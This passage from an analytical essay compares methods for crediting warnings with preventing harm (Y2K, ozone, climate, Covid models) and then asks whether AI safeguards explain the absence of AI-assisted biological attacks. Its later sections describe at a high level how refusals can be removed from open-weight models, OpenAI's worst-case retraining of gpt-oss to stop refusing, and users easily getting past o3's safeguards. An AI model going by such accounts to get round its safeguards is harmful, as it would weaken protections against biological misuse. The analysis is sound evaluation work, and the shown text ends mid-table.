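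Quiggin's point about devices is strong against the most frightening forecasts, which depended on computers hidden inside machinery. It is weaker for ordinary software, because a supplier can correct a program once and send it to customers everywhere. His point about Australia shows that one country could have spent less, but somebody still had to make the fixes that others used. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the heavy spenders wasted much of their money, but weaker evidence that the fault would have done little damage if nobody had repaired anything. Quiggin supported vigorous repair of critical systems. For everything else he preferred "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only after they appear.

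He also argues that the evidence was available by mid-1999. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of the failures would happen during 1999, as companies began financial years that ran into 2000. Nobody reported a critical failure that year, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. The lack of reports is good evidence against many failures, but not against a few. If there were going to be three critical failures, each with a 35% chance of happening in 1999, the chance that none would happen that year was about 27%. With twenty, it was about 1 in 5,500.

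No government followed up its Y2K repairs with a serious study of their costs and benefits. Australia's official account was 17 pages long. Quiggin thinks incentives explain much of the overspending. An official who recommended waiting could be blamed or sued if something broke, while one who recommended repairs could credit the repairs if nothing did. Looking back 25 years later in *Y2K*, Quiggin found that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

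### The ozone layer

Quiggin's method can't work for the ozone layer because the gases that damage it spread around the world, so a country that ignored the problem would have the same atmosphere as one that acted. Scientists have had to simulate what would have happened if the gases had not been controlled.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used widely in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. That treaty and later agreements largely ended CFC production.

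Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated a world in which production of these chemicals grew by 3% a year without restriction. That world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Large losses near both poles lasted all year, whereas the real ozone hole over Antarctica is seasonal. By 2060, summer levels of the radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled across the northern middle latitudes.

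The simulation is credible because scientists had separately tested its chemistry in laboratories and against observations of the atmosphere. In its strangest result, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stays constant until about 2053 and then almost disappears within five years. The reactions that destroy it are the same kind that already open the Antarctic ozone hole. In the tropics, though, a cooling that nobody has observed on that scale sets them off, so the simulated cooling is less certain than the chemistry.

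The tropical collapse also shows that a quiet period can be weak evidence of safety. In the simulated world, someone who measured ozone only in that layer would have found nothing wrong for more than seventy years after 1980, even though the danger was real throughout. They would have needed a tested theory of the cause to recognize the danger.

Atmospheric models can't show how much CFC people would have produced without the treaty. At 3% annual growth, production doubles about every 23 years, while at 1% it takes about 70. Companies or individual governments might also have cut production on their own once they saw the ozone thinning. Newman and colleagues therefore give strong evidence that unrestricted production would have been disastrous, but the treaty deserves credit for preventing the whole 17% loss only if nobody would otherwise have acted.

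### Climate projections

Climate researchers have adjusted old forecasts for what people did afterward. A projection of global warming combines physics with a guess about future emissions. If governments heed the warning and cut emissions, even a model with perfect physics will have predicted too much warming.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. They first compared the warming in each projection with the measured warming over the same years, up to 2017. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the measurements, meaning the difference could plausibly have been zero. Four showed too much warming and three too little.

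Hausfather and colleagues then corrected for the inputs by comparing how much warming came with each unit of "forcing" in the models and in reality. Forcing is the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the balance between the energy Earth receives and the energy it loses, measured in watts per square metre. Suppose a model predicted 0.6°C of warming from 1.5 watts of extra forcing, but forcing rose by only 1 watt and temperatures by 0.4°C. The prediction was 50% too high, but the model's physics was right, since both work out at 0.4°C per watt.

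After this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements. Five projections that had failed now passed, but one from a 1970 paper by J. Murray Mitchell no longer did. Mitchell's model, like several of its time, ignored the time the oceans take to warm up, which made it too sensitive. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too low. These two errors roughly cancelled, so the projection had matched the measured temperatures before the correction.

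The best-known case, like Amodei's, featured in testimony to the US Senate. In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen and his colleagues published three scenarios. Emissions grew quickly in Scenario A, grew more moderately in Scenario B, which they thought the most plausible, and were cut drastically in Scenario C. In the table, a skill score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

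| Hansen's scenario | Forcing in the scenario | Skill by date | Skill after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rose 97% faster than in reality | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | Rose 27% faster than in reality | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Roughly constant after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B overestimated the warming by about 54%. Much of the error came from assuming too much methane and too many halocarbons, the family of chemicals that includes CFCs, which the ozone treaty later restricted. The scenario's forcing was about 27% too high, so the model warmed only about 21% too much per unit of forcing (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21). Hausfather and colleagues judged that consistent with the measurements.

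Scoring only by date would have ranked Scenario C the best of the three, although the same model produced them all. Its score after correction is low because Hausfather and colleagues assumed that warming is proportional to forcing, which works badly when a scenario's forcing is very different from what happened. The most direct test would have been to rerun the old models with real emissions, but they didn't do this.

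The rise from ten to fourteen also overstates how much the correction helped, because the average skill score was 0.69 both before and after. Some projections may have passed the second test partly because forcing is itself uncertain, which makes it easier for a model and the measurements to agree. The correction is most useful for projections like Hansen's, where the inputs were badly wrong and researchers later measured the actual values.

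### Epidemics

On March 16, 2020, a team at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nothing restrained it. The estimate appeared in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), usually known as Report 9. The team simulated individual people who met at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. Their main assumptions were that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die.

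The estimate of 510,000 deaths in Britain applied only if people did nothing, as its defenders point out. The paper gives the figure for the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". Critics have still called it a failed prediction because Britain's death toll stayed well below it.

Given the same wording, defenders should not subtract actual deaths from 510,000 and call the difference lives saved by lockdown. Ferguson and colleagues thought it "highly likely" that people would change their behaviour significantly without government orders. The difference combines the effects of those orders with people's own caution, later vaccines and any error in the model, and nobody can separate these using the death toll alone.

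Report 9 also projected deaths under policies closer to what governments did. It projected about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain if the government isolated the sick, quarantined their households and kept older people apart for a few months. With stronger measures, switched on and off as cases rose and fell, the projected toll over two years ranged from 8,700 to 98,000 at the same infection rate, depending on which measures the government chose and how early it imposed them. Critics who quote only the 510,000 figure leave these projections out, but defenders can't just pick the one closest to the real total, because Britain's measures didn't follow any of these plans exactly.

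A fairer test would put what people did into the model and compare the deaths it predicts with the actual number. In Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon's *CovidSim Report 9*, the team later released files that let others reproduce the report's tables. Reproducing a table shows only that the program gives the published numbers, but the files give outsiders a starting point for the harder test.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which several teams of modellers set up in December 2020, planned for this problem, which made it easier to handle. In most rounds the organisers chose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spread, and gave each a high and a low value, which made four scenarios. Between four and nine teams then projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each scenario, and the hub combined their results. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19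 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response under uncertainty* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the 14 rounds the hub had published by November 2022.

Howerton and colleagues first checked whether the real values fell within the range the scenarios had assumed. For example, if a round's scenarios assumed that either 70% or 80% of people would be vaccinated, a real figure of 75% was within range. The real value was within range for 14 of the 19 factors they could check. They had too little data to check any of the assumptions about restrictions such as social distancing. In seven of the 14 rounds, an unanticipated variant invalidated the scenarios, on average 22 weeks in. Once such a variant made up half of US infections, they stopped using the rest of that round to judge the models.

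Next they tested the models on the weeks and scenarios that had stayed close to reality, about 31% of the total. The ranges in the hub's combined projections should have contained the true number 95% of the time, but did so only about 79% of the time. For a typical single model, the figure was about 40%. The models were overconfident even when their assumptions were roughly right, so unexpected variants don't explain every miss.

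The Delta variant, which spread in the summer of 2021, shows why this separation is useful. The scenarios' range included Delta's actual transmissibility, but the projections got the timing and size of the wave badly wrong. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded faster than expected and that people changed their behaviour when cases were low. For the first Omicron wave, the following winter, the scenarios and the projections were both good.

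They also checked whether the hub had been right for the right reasons. If the models were sound, the scenario closest to reality should usually have given the most accurate projection. It did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. They then compared the hub with a minimum standard, a simple forecast that numbers would stay where they were. The hub beat that forecast by 39% to 58%, depending on the measure. The hub did worse than forecasts made four weeks ahead, but those mostly had newer data.

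To judge the model separately from the scenario, evaluators choose the closest scenario after seeing the outcome. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias the comparison in the hub's favour. As a further check, they suggest rerunning the projections with the assumptions that turned out to be true.

Evaluators can directly check only the projection for the path people took, as with the flood engineer's two figures. The number of lives a vaccine campaign saved is the difference between the projections with and without it, and Howerton and colleagues say their evaluation didn't try to test such differences.

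### Which of these methods AI misuse allows

| Method | What it needs | Whether AI-assisted biological attacks provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare places that did less (year 2000 fault) | People who faced the same danger with few precautions, and harm common enough to show up | Partly. Some models have weak safeguards, but attacks are too rare |
| Simulate the untreated world (ozone) | A model of the cause that researchers have tested piece by piece | For a few steps only |
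| Correct the old forecast (climate) | Measured inputs, and a forecast that says how they affect the outcome | Some inputs, but Amodei's forecast doesn't connect them to an amount of danger |
| Separate the scenario from the model (epidemics) | Conditions that a scorer can check, and many forecasts | Possible for future warnings |

Some AI developers protect their models less than others, which provides a rough comparison group, but the harm may be too rare for the comparison to show much soon. Y2K campaigners expected Italy's computers to fail within days and sceptics expected them to work, so a single week was enough to test the two views. With AI, even someone who accepts the expert survey's estimates of the yearly risk expects no epidemic for decades, with or without safeguards. Piggybacking also distorts the comparison. If a DNA supplier screens its customers, it blocks people who use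 an unprotected model as well, which makes that model look safer than it is.

The causal model is the weakest point. Righetti's stages of an attack are a reasonable start, and the 2025 laboratory trial tested part of one stage by measuring what lab work novices can do with AI's help. Nobody has measured how many people would try an attack, or how many of them an AI's refusal to help would deter. The upper end of Righetti's range for the yearly risk with AI coaching was almost 90 times the lower end. Chemists can measure how fast chlorine destroys ozone and expect the same rate next year, but an attacker whom one chatbot turns away can try another, hire a biologist or give up.

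Inputs, such as the strength of guardrails, are more promising. Developers can count the dangerous requests their filters block, and outside testers can record how easily people get past them. But a climate scenario links a given amount of forcing to an amount of warming, and Amodei never stated how much danger would remain with guardrails of a given strength. Without that link, even perfect records of the guardrails couldn't correct his forecast. Testing a model with its guardrails off avoids this problem for his claim about capability, but not for his fear that more people would be able to attack, which depends on what the public can access.

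The epidemic method would be the easiest to adopt because a warning written as a pair of forecasts, with a panel to rule on the condition, already resembles the hub's scenarios. The warning would also need enough short-term forecasts under each condition for a scorer to test the warner's model of the danger.

The claim that a harm was prevented needs its own evidence. For the ozone layer, that evidence includes decades of tested chemistry. People who made the claim about the year 2000 fault mostly pointed to the quiet New Year, though Italy had provided a better test they could have studied. So far, the evidence that safeguards prevented an AI-assisted attack is closer to the year 2000 case. Researchers could test a narrower claim, such as that a model's filters kept novices from completing a laboratory task they would otherwise have completed. They could give some novices the filtered model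 and others the unfiltered one, but if the unfiltered model gave no measurable help, as in 2025, the filters would have nothing to prevent.

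## Testing whether safeguards explain the absence of AI-assisted biological attacks

Safeguards prevented an AI-assisted biological attack only if someone wanted to carry one out, would have succeeded with AI's help, and failed or gave up because of a refusal, a ban or a rejected DNA order. Nobody has publicly identified such a person. At least five other explanations fit the absence of an attack, but they predict different evidence.

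| Explanation | What people should see if it is true |
|---|---|
| Safeguards stopped attacks | Some blocked users turn out to have had real plans and materials, and some move to unprotected models |
| The models help too little | People do no better in a laboratory with an unfiltered model than with the internet |
| Hands-on skill and materials are the real barrier | People with sound AI-written plans still fail at the bench, and trained people gain more from AI than novices do |
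| Few people want to attack | Serious requests are rare even where nothing blocks them, and people who already have the skill don't attack |
| It is too early | Arrests and abandoned plots appear over the next few years, before any successful attack |
| Attempts went undetected | Old cases keep turning up in court files, police searches and reviews of chat logs |

Several of these can be true together. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Removing one barrier matters less when the others are strong. Righetti also reports that the usual explanation for the lack of epidemic terrorism is technical difficulty, which is partly why people rarely attempt it. Attempts could therefore be rare because the work is hard, even if plenty of people would like to do harm.

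### The safeguards and their dates

When Amodei testified in July 2023, Anthropic was training Claude to refuse harmful requests, watching for users who broke its rules, and filtering for dangerous biological content. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, including classifiers that check users' messages and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful information. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), only the Opus 4 family had this protection as of September 2025, though staff monitored all the company's models for misuse.

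OpenAI acted at about the same time. *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk* (Nolan, 2025) reported the company's warning in June 2025, and in July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology. In June 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 protections for both of its chemical and biological danger levels. That September, Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that technology firms were "scrambling" to reduce the threat.

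DNA screening is much older than these measures. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins the history of screening in 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that people could misuse the technology. By the mid-2000s, private groups had developed screening software that gene-synthesis companies could use voluntarily. Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told a House subcommittee in 2025 that more than 30 leading suppliers, mostly American, had committed to screening, but that no federal law required all of them to do it (*Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*).

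The US government has promoted DNA synthesis screening mainly through research funding. In April 2024 the White House told federally funded life scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that met its screening requirements, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency. In May 2025 a new administration ordered agencies to revise or replace that framework. The replacement was due within 90 days but appeared on November 5, 2026, fifteen months late.

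*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, describes a policy stricter than the one it replaced. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that a federal standards agency has checked, and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals.

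| Date | Safeguard | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s onwards | Voluntary screening of DNA orders | Customers of participating suppliers |
| July 2023 | Refusals, monitoring and early filters | Claude users |
| April 2024 | US framework for buying synthetic DNA | Federally funded researchers |
| May 2025 | Real-time classifiers | Claude Opus 4 users |
| July 2025 | "High" designation in biology | ChatGPT agent users |
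| June 2026 | Protections for both chemical and biological danger levels | Claude Mythos 5 users |
| November 2026 | Stricter US policy, in full force from October 2027 | Federally funded researchers |

Experts cautiously welcomed the November policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse but found some key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it applies only in the United States. It may have some influence abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to the US market could spread screening without a treaty, and notes parallel efforts in the United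 Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand.

Congress could extend screening to everyone. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill introduced in January 2026 that would make gene-synthesis companies screen orders and customers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed a letter in June asking for such a law, according to Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In mid-November, NTI was still urging Congress to merge the Senate bill with one in the House.

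These dates limit how much safeguards can explain the absence of attacks. Mandatory screening of all US orders can't have prevented an attack by November 2026, because it didn't exist. The expert survey's estimate of a 0.4% yearly risk assumed that major economies required screening, so it doesn't apply to 2026. Voluntary screening may well have stopped someone, but it was already in place when Amodei spoke.

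The effect of the AI protections is hard to test because companies strengthened them just as their models were becoming capable enough to worry about. Before May 2025 the protections were lighter, but the models were also weaker, so the absence of attacks in that period is weak evidence about what would happen if strong models had light protections. A scorer needs to find a capable model that people could use without the stronger protections.

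### Capable models without the stronger protections

OpenAI's o3 is one candidate for this test. In April 2025, it was outscoring most expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI judged o3 to be below its High level of biological capability, and didn't treat any product as High until three months later. Ordinary safety training limited what users could do with o3, but most novices in Zhang and colleagues' study said they had little trouble with the safeguards on o3 and similar models.

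Constantin reported that Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors while its biological filters were off. That is a large gap in coverage, but contractors are easier to trace than anonymous members of the public, so these chats aren't a good test of what the public would do without the filters.

Open-weight models come closer to being an untreated group, since nobody polices the downloaded copies. Refusals are imperfect on every model, and a determined user can remove them from an open-weight one.

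Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it studied how dangerous a skilled, well-funded attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a computing budget in the millions of dollars, enough to retrain an existing model but not to develop one from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and to be as capable in biology as they could make it.

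The retrained model beat o3 by one point on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other three biology tests. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored about the same as o3 on average across four tests from SecureBio.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained gpt-oss with open-weight models that people could already download. On most of OpenAI's tests, at least one of these models scored close to it. On the SecureBio tests, the retrained gpt-oss scored only about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model, when both could browse the web. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

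OpenAI was careful to test a version of gpt-oss that an attacker might produce, as well as the version it planned to publish. But the researchers didn't give the rival models the same extra training. They acknowledge that this understates what those models could do at worst. It strengthens the case that gpt-oss added little, but makes the results less reassuring about open-weight models as a whole.

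Comparing each release with the last can also hide a large total change. If ten developers took turns publishing a model 3 points better than the best one available, every release would look minor, but the tenth would be 30 points above the starting level. A scorer who wants to know whether the public has access to a dangerous model needs to know the absolute level of capability.

One possible safeguard for open-weight models is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can switch that off afterwards. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous biological content and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction, although the researchers had expected o4-mini to do better.

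### What a quiet open-weight record would show

By November 2026, a model whose worst-case version roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests had been publicly downloadable for about fifteen months. Nobody has publicly tied a biological attack to it. This is weak evidence against the idea that only refusals and bans prevent attacks using o3-level models, because an attacker could have avoided both by downloading this model.

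The absence of attacks by people using downloadable models is very weak evidence about the stronger models of 2026. Models about as capable as o3 gave novices no clear help in the 2025 laboratory trial, so we would expect no attacks from people who download similar ones. The absence would be more informative if people could download something as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that Anthropic thought had probably crossed its lower weapons threshold.

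Whether open-weight models can serve as the untreated group depends on how far they trail closed models. On SecureBio's tests, the gap between o3's published results and a comparable version of gpt-oss was about four months. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, which dates from April 2026, a comparable open-weight model would have arrived around August, and the untreated group would have about three months of history. With a one-year gap, the model wouldn't arrive until April 2027, and the group wouldn't exist yet. The four-month figure is a single measurement from 2025, made only on biology tests and after expensive retraining, so it doesn't establish the gap for 2026. A lag measured on general coding or mathematics tests wouldn't establish it either.

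Suppose an equally capable open-weight model existed, and safeguards on the closed models turned away four determined attackers a year. If half of them switched to the open model, there should be about two attempts a year. If every attempt became known, the chance of a year with no known attempts would be about 14%, so such a year would be fair evidence that the safeguards weren't turning away that many people. If only one attempt in four became known, the chance would be about 61%, and such a year would be weak evidence of this.

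Misuse of open-weight models is hard to detect, because investigators may learn what someone did with a model at home only if they seize the computer. The users of these models also differ from other users, because someone planning a crime has a good reason to prefer a model that nobody monitors. A few cases involving open-weight models therefore wouldn't prove that closed models' safeguards had prevented a similar number.

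An absence of attacks would not show that safeguards in general are useless, because the voluntary checks on DNA orders also apply to people who download a model.

### The argument from hands-on skill

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, of George Mason University, has interviewed scientists who worked on the former American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. She told Semafor (*Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2023) that people tend to imagine technology advancing in a straight line and forget the difficulties its users run into. Her research suggested that each stage of making a weapon needs different, highly trained experts, including specialists in the particular germ. She said AI might one day replace some of their work, but not the practical judgement gained from years in a laboratory, which she thinks matters especially in biology because living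 material is so fragile.

She bases her argument on past attempts to make these weapons, in which written instructions weren't enough. Her argument also fits the results of the 2025 trial, in which very few novices completed the core tasks, with or without AI.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024), the most thorough sceptical review, examined the published studies of whether chatbots helped people plan an attack. An early study reported that chatbots could help students with no scientific training, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. Later studies by RAND and OpenAI included one. RAND tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, half of them biologists with PhDs, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave few details.

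Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk. They stressed that information is only an early stage in a process that also requires materials, specialist skills and laboratory work, and that nobody had measured how better information affected the later stages. They added that their conclusion might not hold for more capable models. Several of them worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which had a commercial interest in lighter rules. Anthropic likewise has an interest in its chief executive being right.

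Later work undermined the planning part of their case. In Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to write plans, which biodefence experts then graded. Participants with AI made substantially fewer critical errors than those with only the internet. The finding that AI gave no clear help with planning was therefore accurate for the models of 2023 but out of date by mid-2025. The trial assessed only written plans, so it did not test Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument, which was about laboratory work.

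In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people carried out fairly basic procedures in a real laboratory. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge might be a smaller obstacle than many experts believed.

The study of eight people doing basic tasks is weak evidence, and the 2025 trial, which was nineteen times as large and used harder tasks, had the opposite result. A sensible reading of both is that beginners can learn simple techniques quickly but struggle to combine them into a long, difficult sequence. However, the later study of the participants' notebooks found that many who seemed to fail for lack of skill had been following a plan that couldn't have worked. Better models might correct such plans, but they are less likely to make up for poor manual skill.

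Pannu's testimony doesn't answer Ben Ouagrham-Gormley directly, but it describes a development that bears on the argument, the success of some models on the Virology Capabilities Test. If a model can identify what went wrong in a failed experiment, it has some of the knowledge that people used to pick up only from a mentor. But the 2025 trial suggests that novices have trouble turning such advice into results.

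Machines are also taking over some laboratory work. Pannu told the subcommittee that laboratory equipment increasingly runs on computer code, which reduces the expertise and labour needed at each step. She cited a test in which the best models outperformed most human experts at tasks such as managing laboratory robots. If this continues, the skill barrier could fall even if people's own skills don't improve.

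That would be a significant change, but it is some way off for a lone attacker. The automated laboratories Pannu mentioned are large, government-backed projects, including one under a $47 million US contract. If people rent time in such a laboratory, its operator can check what they are doing. Automation might therefore weaken the skill barrier but also create a new place for a safeguard.

### Few attackers, little time and poor visibility

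Biological attacks were rare long before AI chatbots existed. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a medical journal's finding that biological agents account for 0.02% of terrorist attacks in history. Terrorists may not want to use them, or may find bombs and guns much easier, but the figure doesn't show which.

People who already have the skills are a better test, because difficulty isn't what stops them. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have both the skills and access to the materials. Suppose that number stayed the same for ten years and none of them deliberately started an epidemic. If one in 100,000 had tried and succeeded each year, about three epidemics would be expected over the decade, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5%. So willingness to attack is probably rarer than that among experts, unless most attempts fail or go unnoticed. It isn't zero,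 since the FBI's main suspect in the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 was a microbiologist at an army biodefence laboratory.

The absence of attacks by 30,000 experts is reassuring about those experts, but much less so about a larger group. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could engineer a virus without AI coaching, and about 981,000 with it. If one in 100,000 of the larger group tried each year, there would be roughly ten attempts a year. Righetti assumes a far lower rate of about 0.3 attempts a year per million PhD biologists, and a still lower rate for people with less training. No one has good data on these rates, and the absence of attacks by experts can't show how many of the people who would need AI coaching would be dangerous.

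Attacks may also be absent because too little time has passed. If the relevant capability arrived between April and June 2026, would-be attackers had had five to seven months to use it by mid-November. Righetti notes that an attacker would have to work unnoticed for several months. Even someone who started on the first day might therefore not have finished. People who date the capability from o3 in April 2025 can't explain the absence of attacks this way, because they have to account for nineteen months.

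Undetected attempts could account for the lack of known plots, but hardly for the lack of an epidemic large enough to fit Amodei's warning.

### What developers have reported

Developers have the most direct evidence about their own safeguards but have published little of it. Anthropic's September 2025 account describes how its classifiers and monitoring work but doesn't report how many people they stopped. Its 2026 misuse report doesn't identify a prevented attack either, since Anthropic did not accuse any of the scientists it banned of intending harm.

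The ChatGPT cases that Mediafax summarised fit less well with the claim that safeguards worked, because the refusals had failed before OpenAI banned the accounts. If no attack followed, there may have been another reason, such as the work being too difficult or the users not being serious. The bans might still have helped by cutting off further advice or frightening users who had thought nobody was watching.

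Even a full count of blocked requests would be easy to misread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send a company 100 million questions about biology in a year and that ten come from people who want to carry out an attack. A filter that catches all ten and wrongly blocks one in 10,000 of the rest will block about 10,010 questions, only about one in a thousand of which came from an attacker. The company could truthfully announce that it had blocked ten thousand requests flagged as dangerous, and readers could easily mistake that for the number of attackers.

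The company would also be assessing its own safeguards, since it decides what counts as dangerous, which cases to publish and whether to call a ban a success. An outside reviewer with access to the logs could check those judgements and ask about what the published reports leave out, such as how many banned users opened new accounts or how often staff later found something the filters had missed.

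### How far the evidence separates the explanations

The weakness of AI models is probably enough to explain the absence of AI-assisted biological attacks before mid-2025. Safeguards probably contributed little in that period, because the help they withheld wouldn't have made much difference. Studies until then found little benefit even from AI help with planning, and the laboratory trial found no clear benefit from the models available in summer 2025.

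Since the spring of 2026, the evidence barely distinguishes between the explanations. The models are stronger, nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial, and only a few months have passed. Safeguards could be preventing attacks in this period. But people willing to attack are rare enough to explain a few months without an attack, and the evidence of that rarity goes back much further.

A new laboratory trial could narrow down the explanations for the absence of attacks if it gave an unfiltered 2026 model to some novices and some people with scientific training, and compared them with similar people using the internet. If neither group did better with the model, the best explanation would be that models help too little. If only the trained people did better, a lack of hands-on skill would appear to be the main barrier for people without training. A large benefit for novices would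 count against both explanations, but it wouldn't show whether safeguards had stopped anyone, because the participants would be volunteers with no wish to attack.

Testing whether safeguards have prevented attacks requires finding out what the blocked users were doing. Suppose several AI companies gave an independent body their 200 most serious biological cases, and police checked whether the users had begun to gather materials for a weapon. If 1% of such users had, the chance of finding at least one would be about 87%. If only 0.1% had, it would be about 18%. Finding at least one confirmed case would therefore favour the higher figure by nearly five to one. A review could produce that evidence within a year or so, whereas it would take generations to get comparable evidence by counting years without an epidemic.

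Most of the 200 would probably be students, novelists and legitimate researchers, and police visits would be a serious intrusion for people who had only typed a question. A court or regulator might have to set the threshold for handing over a name. The review would also miss anyone who had used an open-weight model from the start. But it would look for someone who meant to attack and was stopped by a safeguard. The safeguards explanation requires such a person, and no published research has yet looked for one.

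## Dividing the credit for harm that did not happen

If investigators found an attacker whom a safeguard had stopped, Amodei wouldn't automatically deserve the credit, because the safeguard might have existed without his testimony. Whether he described the danger correctly is a separate question, since a warning can be accurate without leading to a safeguard, or lead to one despite being inaccurate.

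In Victorian London, the physician John Snow argued from 1849 that people caught cholera by drinking contaminated water. He was right, but most health officials went on blaming foul air until after he died in June 1858. That summer the Thames smelled so bad that Parliament agreed to pay for new sewers, and many supporters of the plan believed the smell itself caused disease. When cholera returned in 1866, it was worst in a part of the East End that the new sewers didn't yet serve.

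Snow earns accuracy credit but little influence credit for the sewers. The campaigners against bad smells had the cause wrong, but they earn influence credit because they helped get the sewers built, which saved many lives.

### Two links in the chain

A warning earns influence credit only if it led to a safeguard and that safeguard reduced the harm. The evidence for one of these links can be much stronger than the evidence for the other. John Koskinen said experts had persuaded him that the year 2000 bug was dangerous, so their warnings reached someone with power. But Italy's uneventful New Year suggests that much of the repair work prevented little harm.

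The dates rule out part of the first link for Amodei's testimony, which can't have caused precautions that came before it. Claude's refusals and the voluntary screening of DNA orders already existed. Four days before the hearing, seven AI companies, including Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test their models for biological dangers.

Amodei's Senate testimony may have led to later safeguards, but he ran Anthropic and could have ordered stronger filters for Claude without testifying. To credit the testimony with the 2024 rules on buying synthetic DNA, a scorer would want evidence such as an early draft that cites it or an official who says it changed their mind.

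Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic helped pass laws in California, New York and Illinois. He describes them as transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Such laws might reduce biological risk indirectly by exposing weak safeguards. But the company's lobbying in 2025 and 2026 was a different act from the 2023 testimony, so any credit for it should be counted separately.

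### The size of the credit

A scorer can combine the two links in one formula:

**Influence credit = (risk without the safeguard − risk with it) × (chance of the safeguard with the warning − chance without the warning)**

In one AI scenario, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them, a difference of 0.85 percentage points. If a warning raised the chance of getting those safeguards from 60% to 90% (both invented figures), it would get credit for reducing the yearly risk by 0.85 × 0.30, or 0.255 percentage points. That is at least 255 expected deaths avoided each year.

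Nobody has earned that credit yet. The 1.25% is based on the assumption that AI lets half of non-experts make live influenza virus, and nobody has shown that any AI system can do that. The 0.4% depends on two safeguards, including a law on DNA screening, so a warning that led one company to improve its filters would have brought about only part of those safeguards.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the inputs. Its third row sets the risk without safeguards at 0.7%, which is what Parry and colleagues' forecasters estimated if a future trial were to find a large benefit for novices. Combining figures from two surveys is crude, but it gives a sense of scale.

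| Case | Cut in yearly risk | Rise in the safeguards' chance | Credit | Expected deaths avoided a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures above | 0.85 points | 60% to 90% | 0.255 points | at least 255 |
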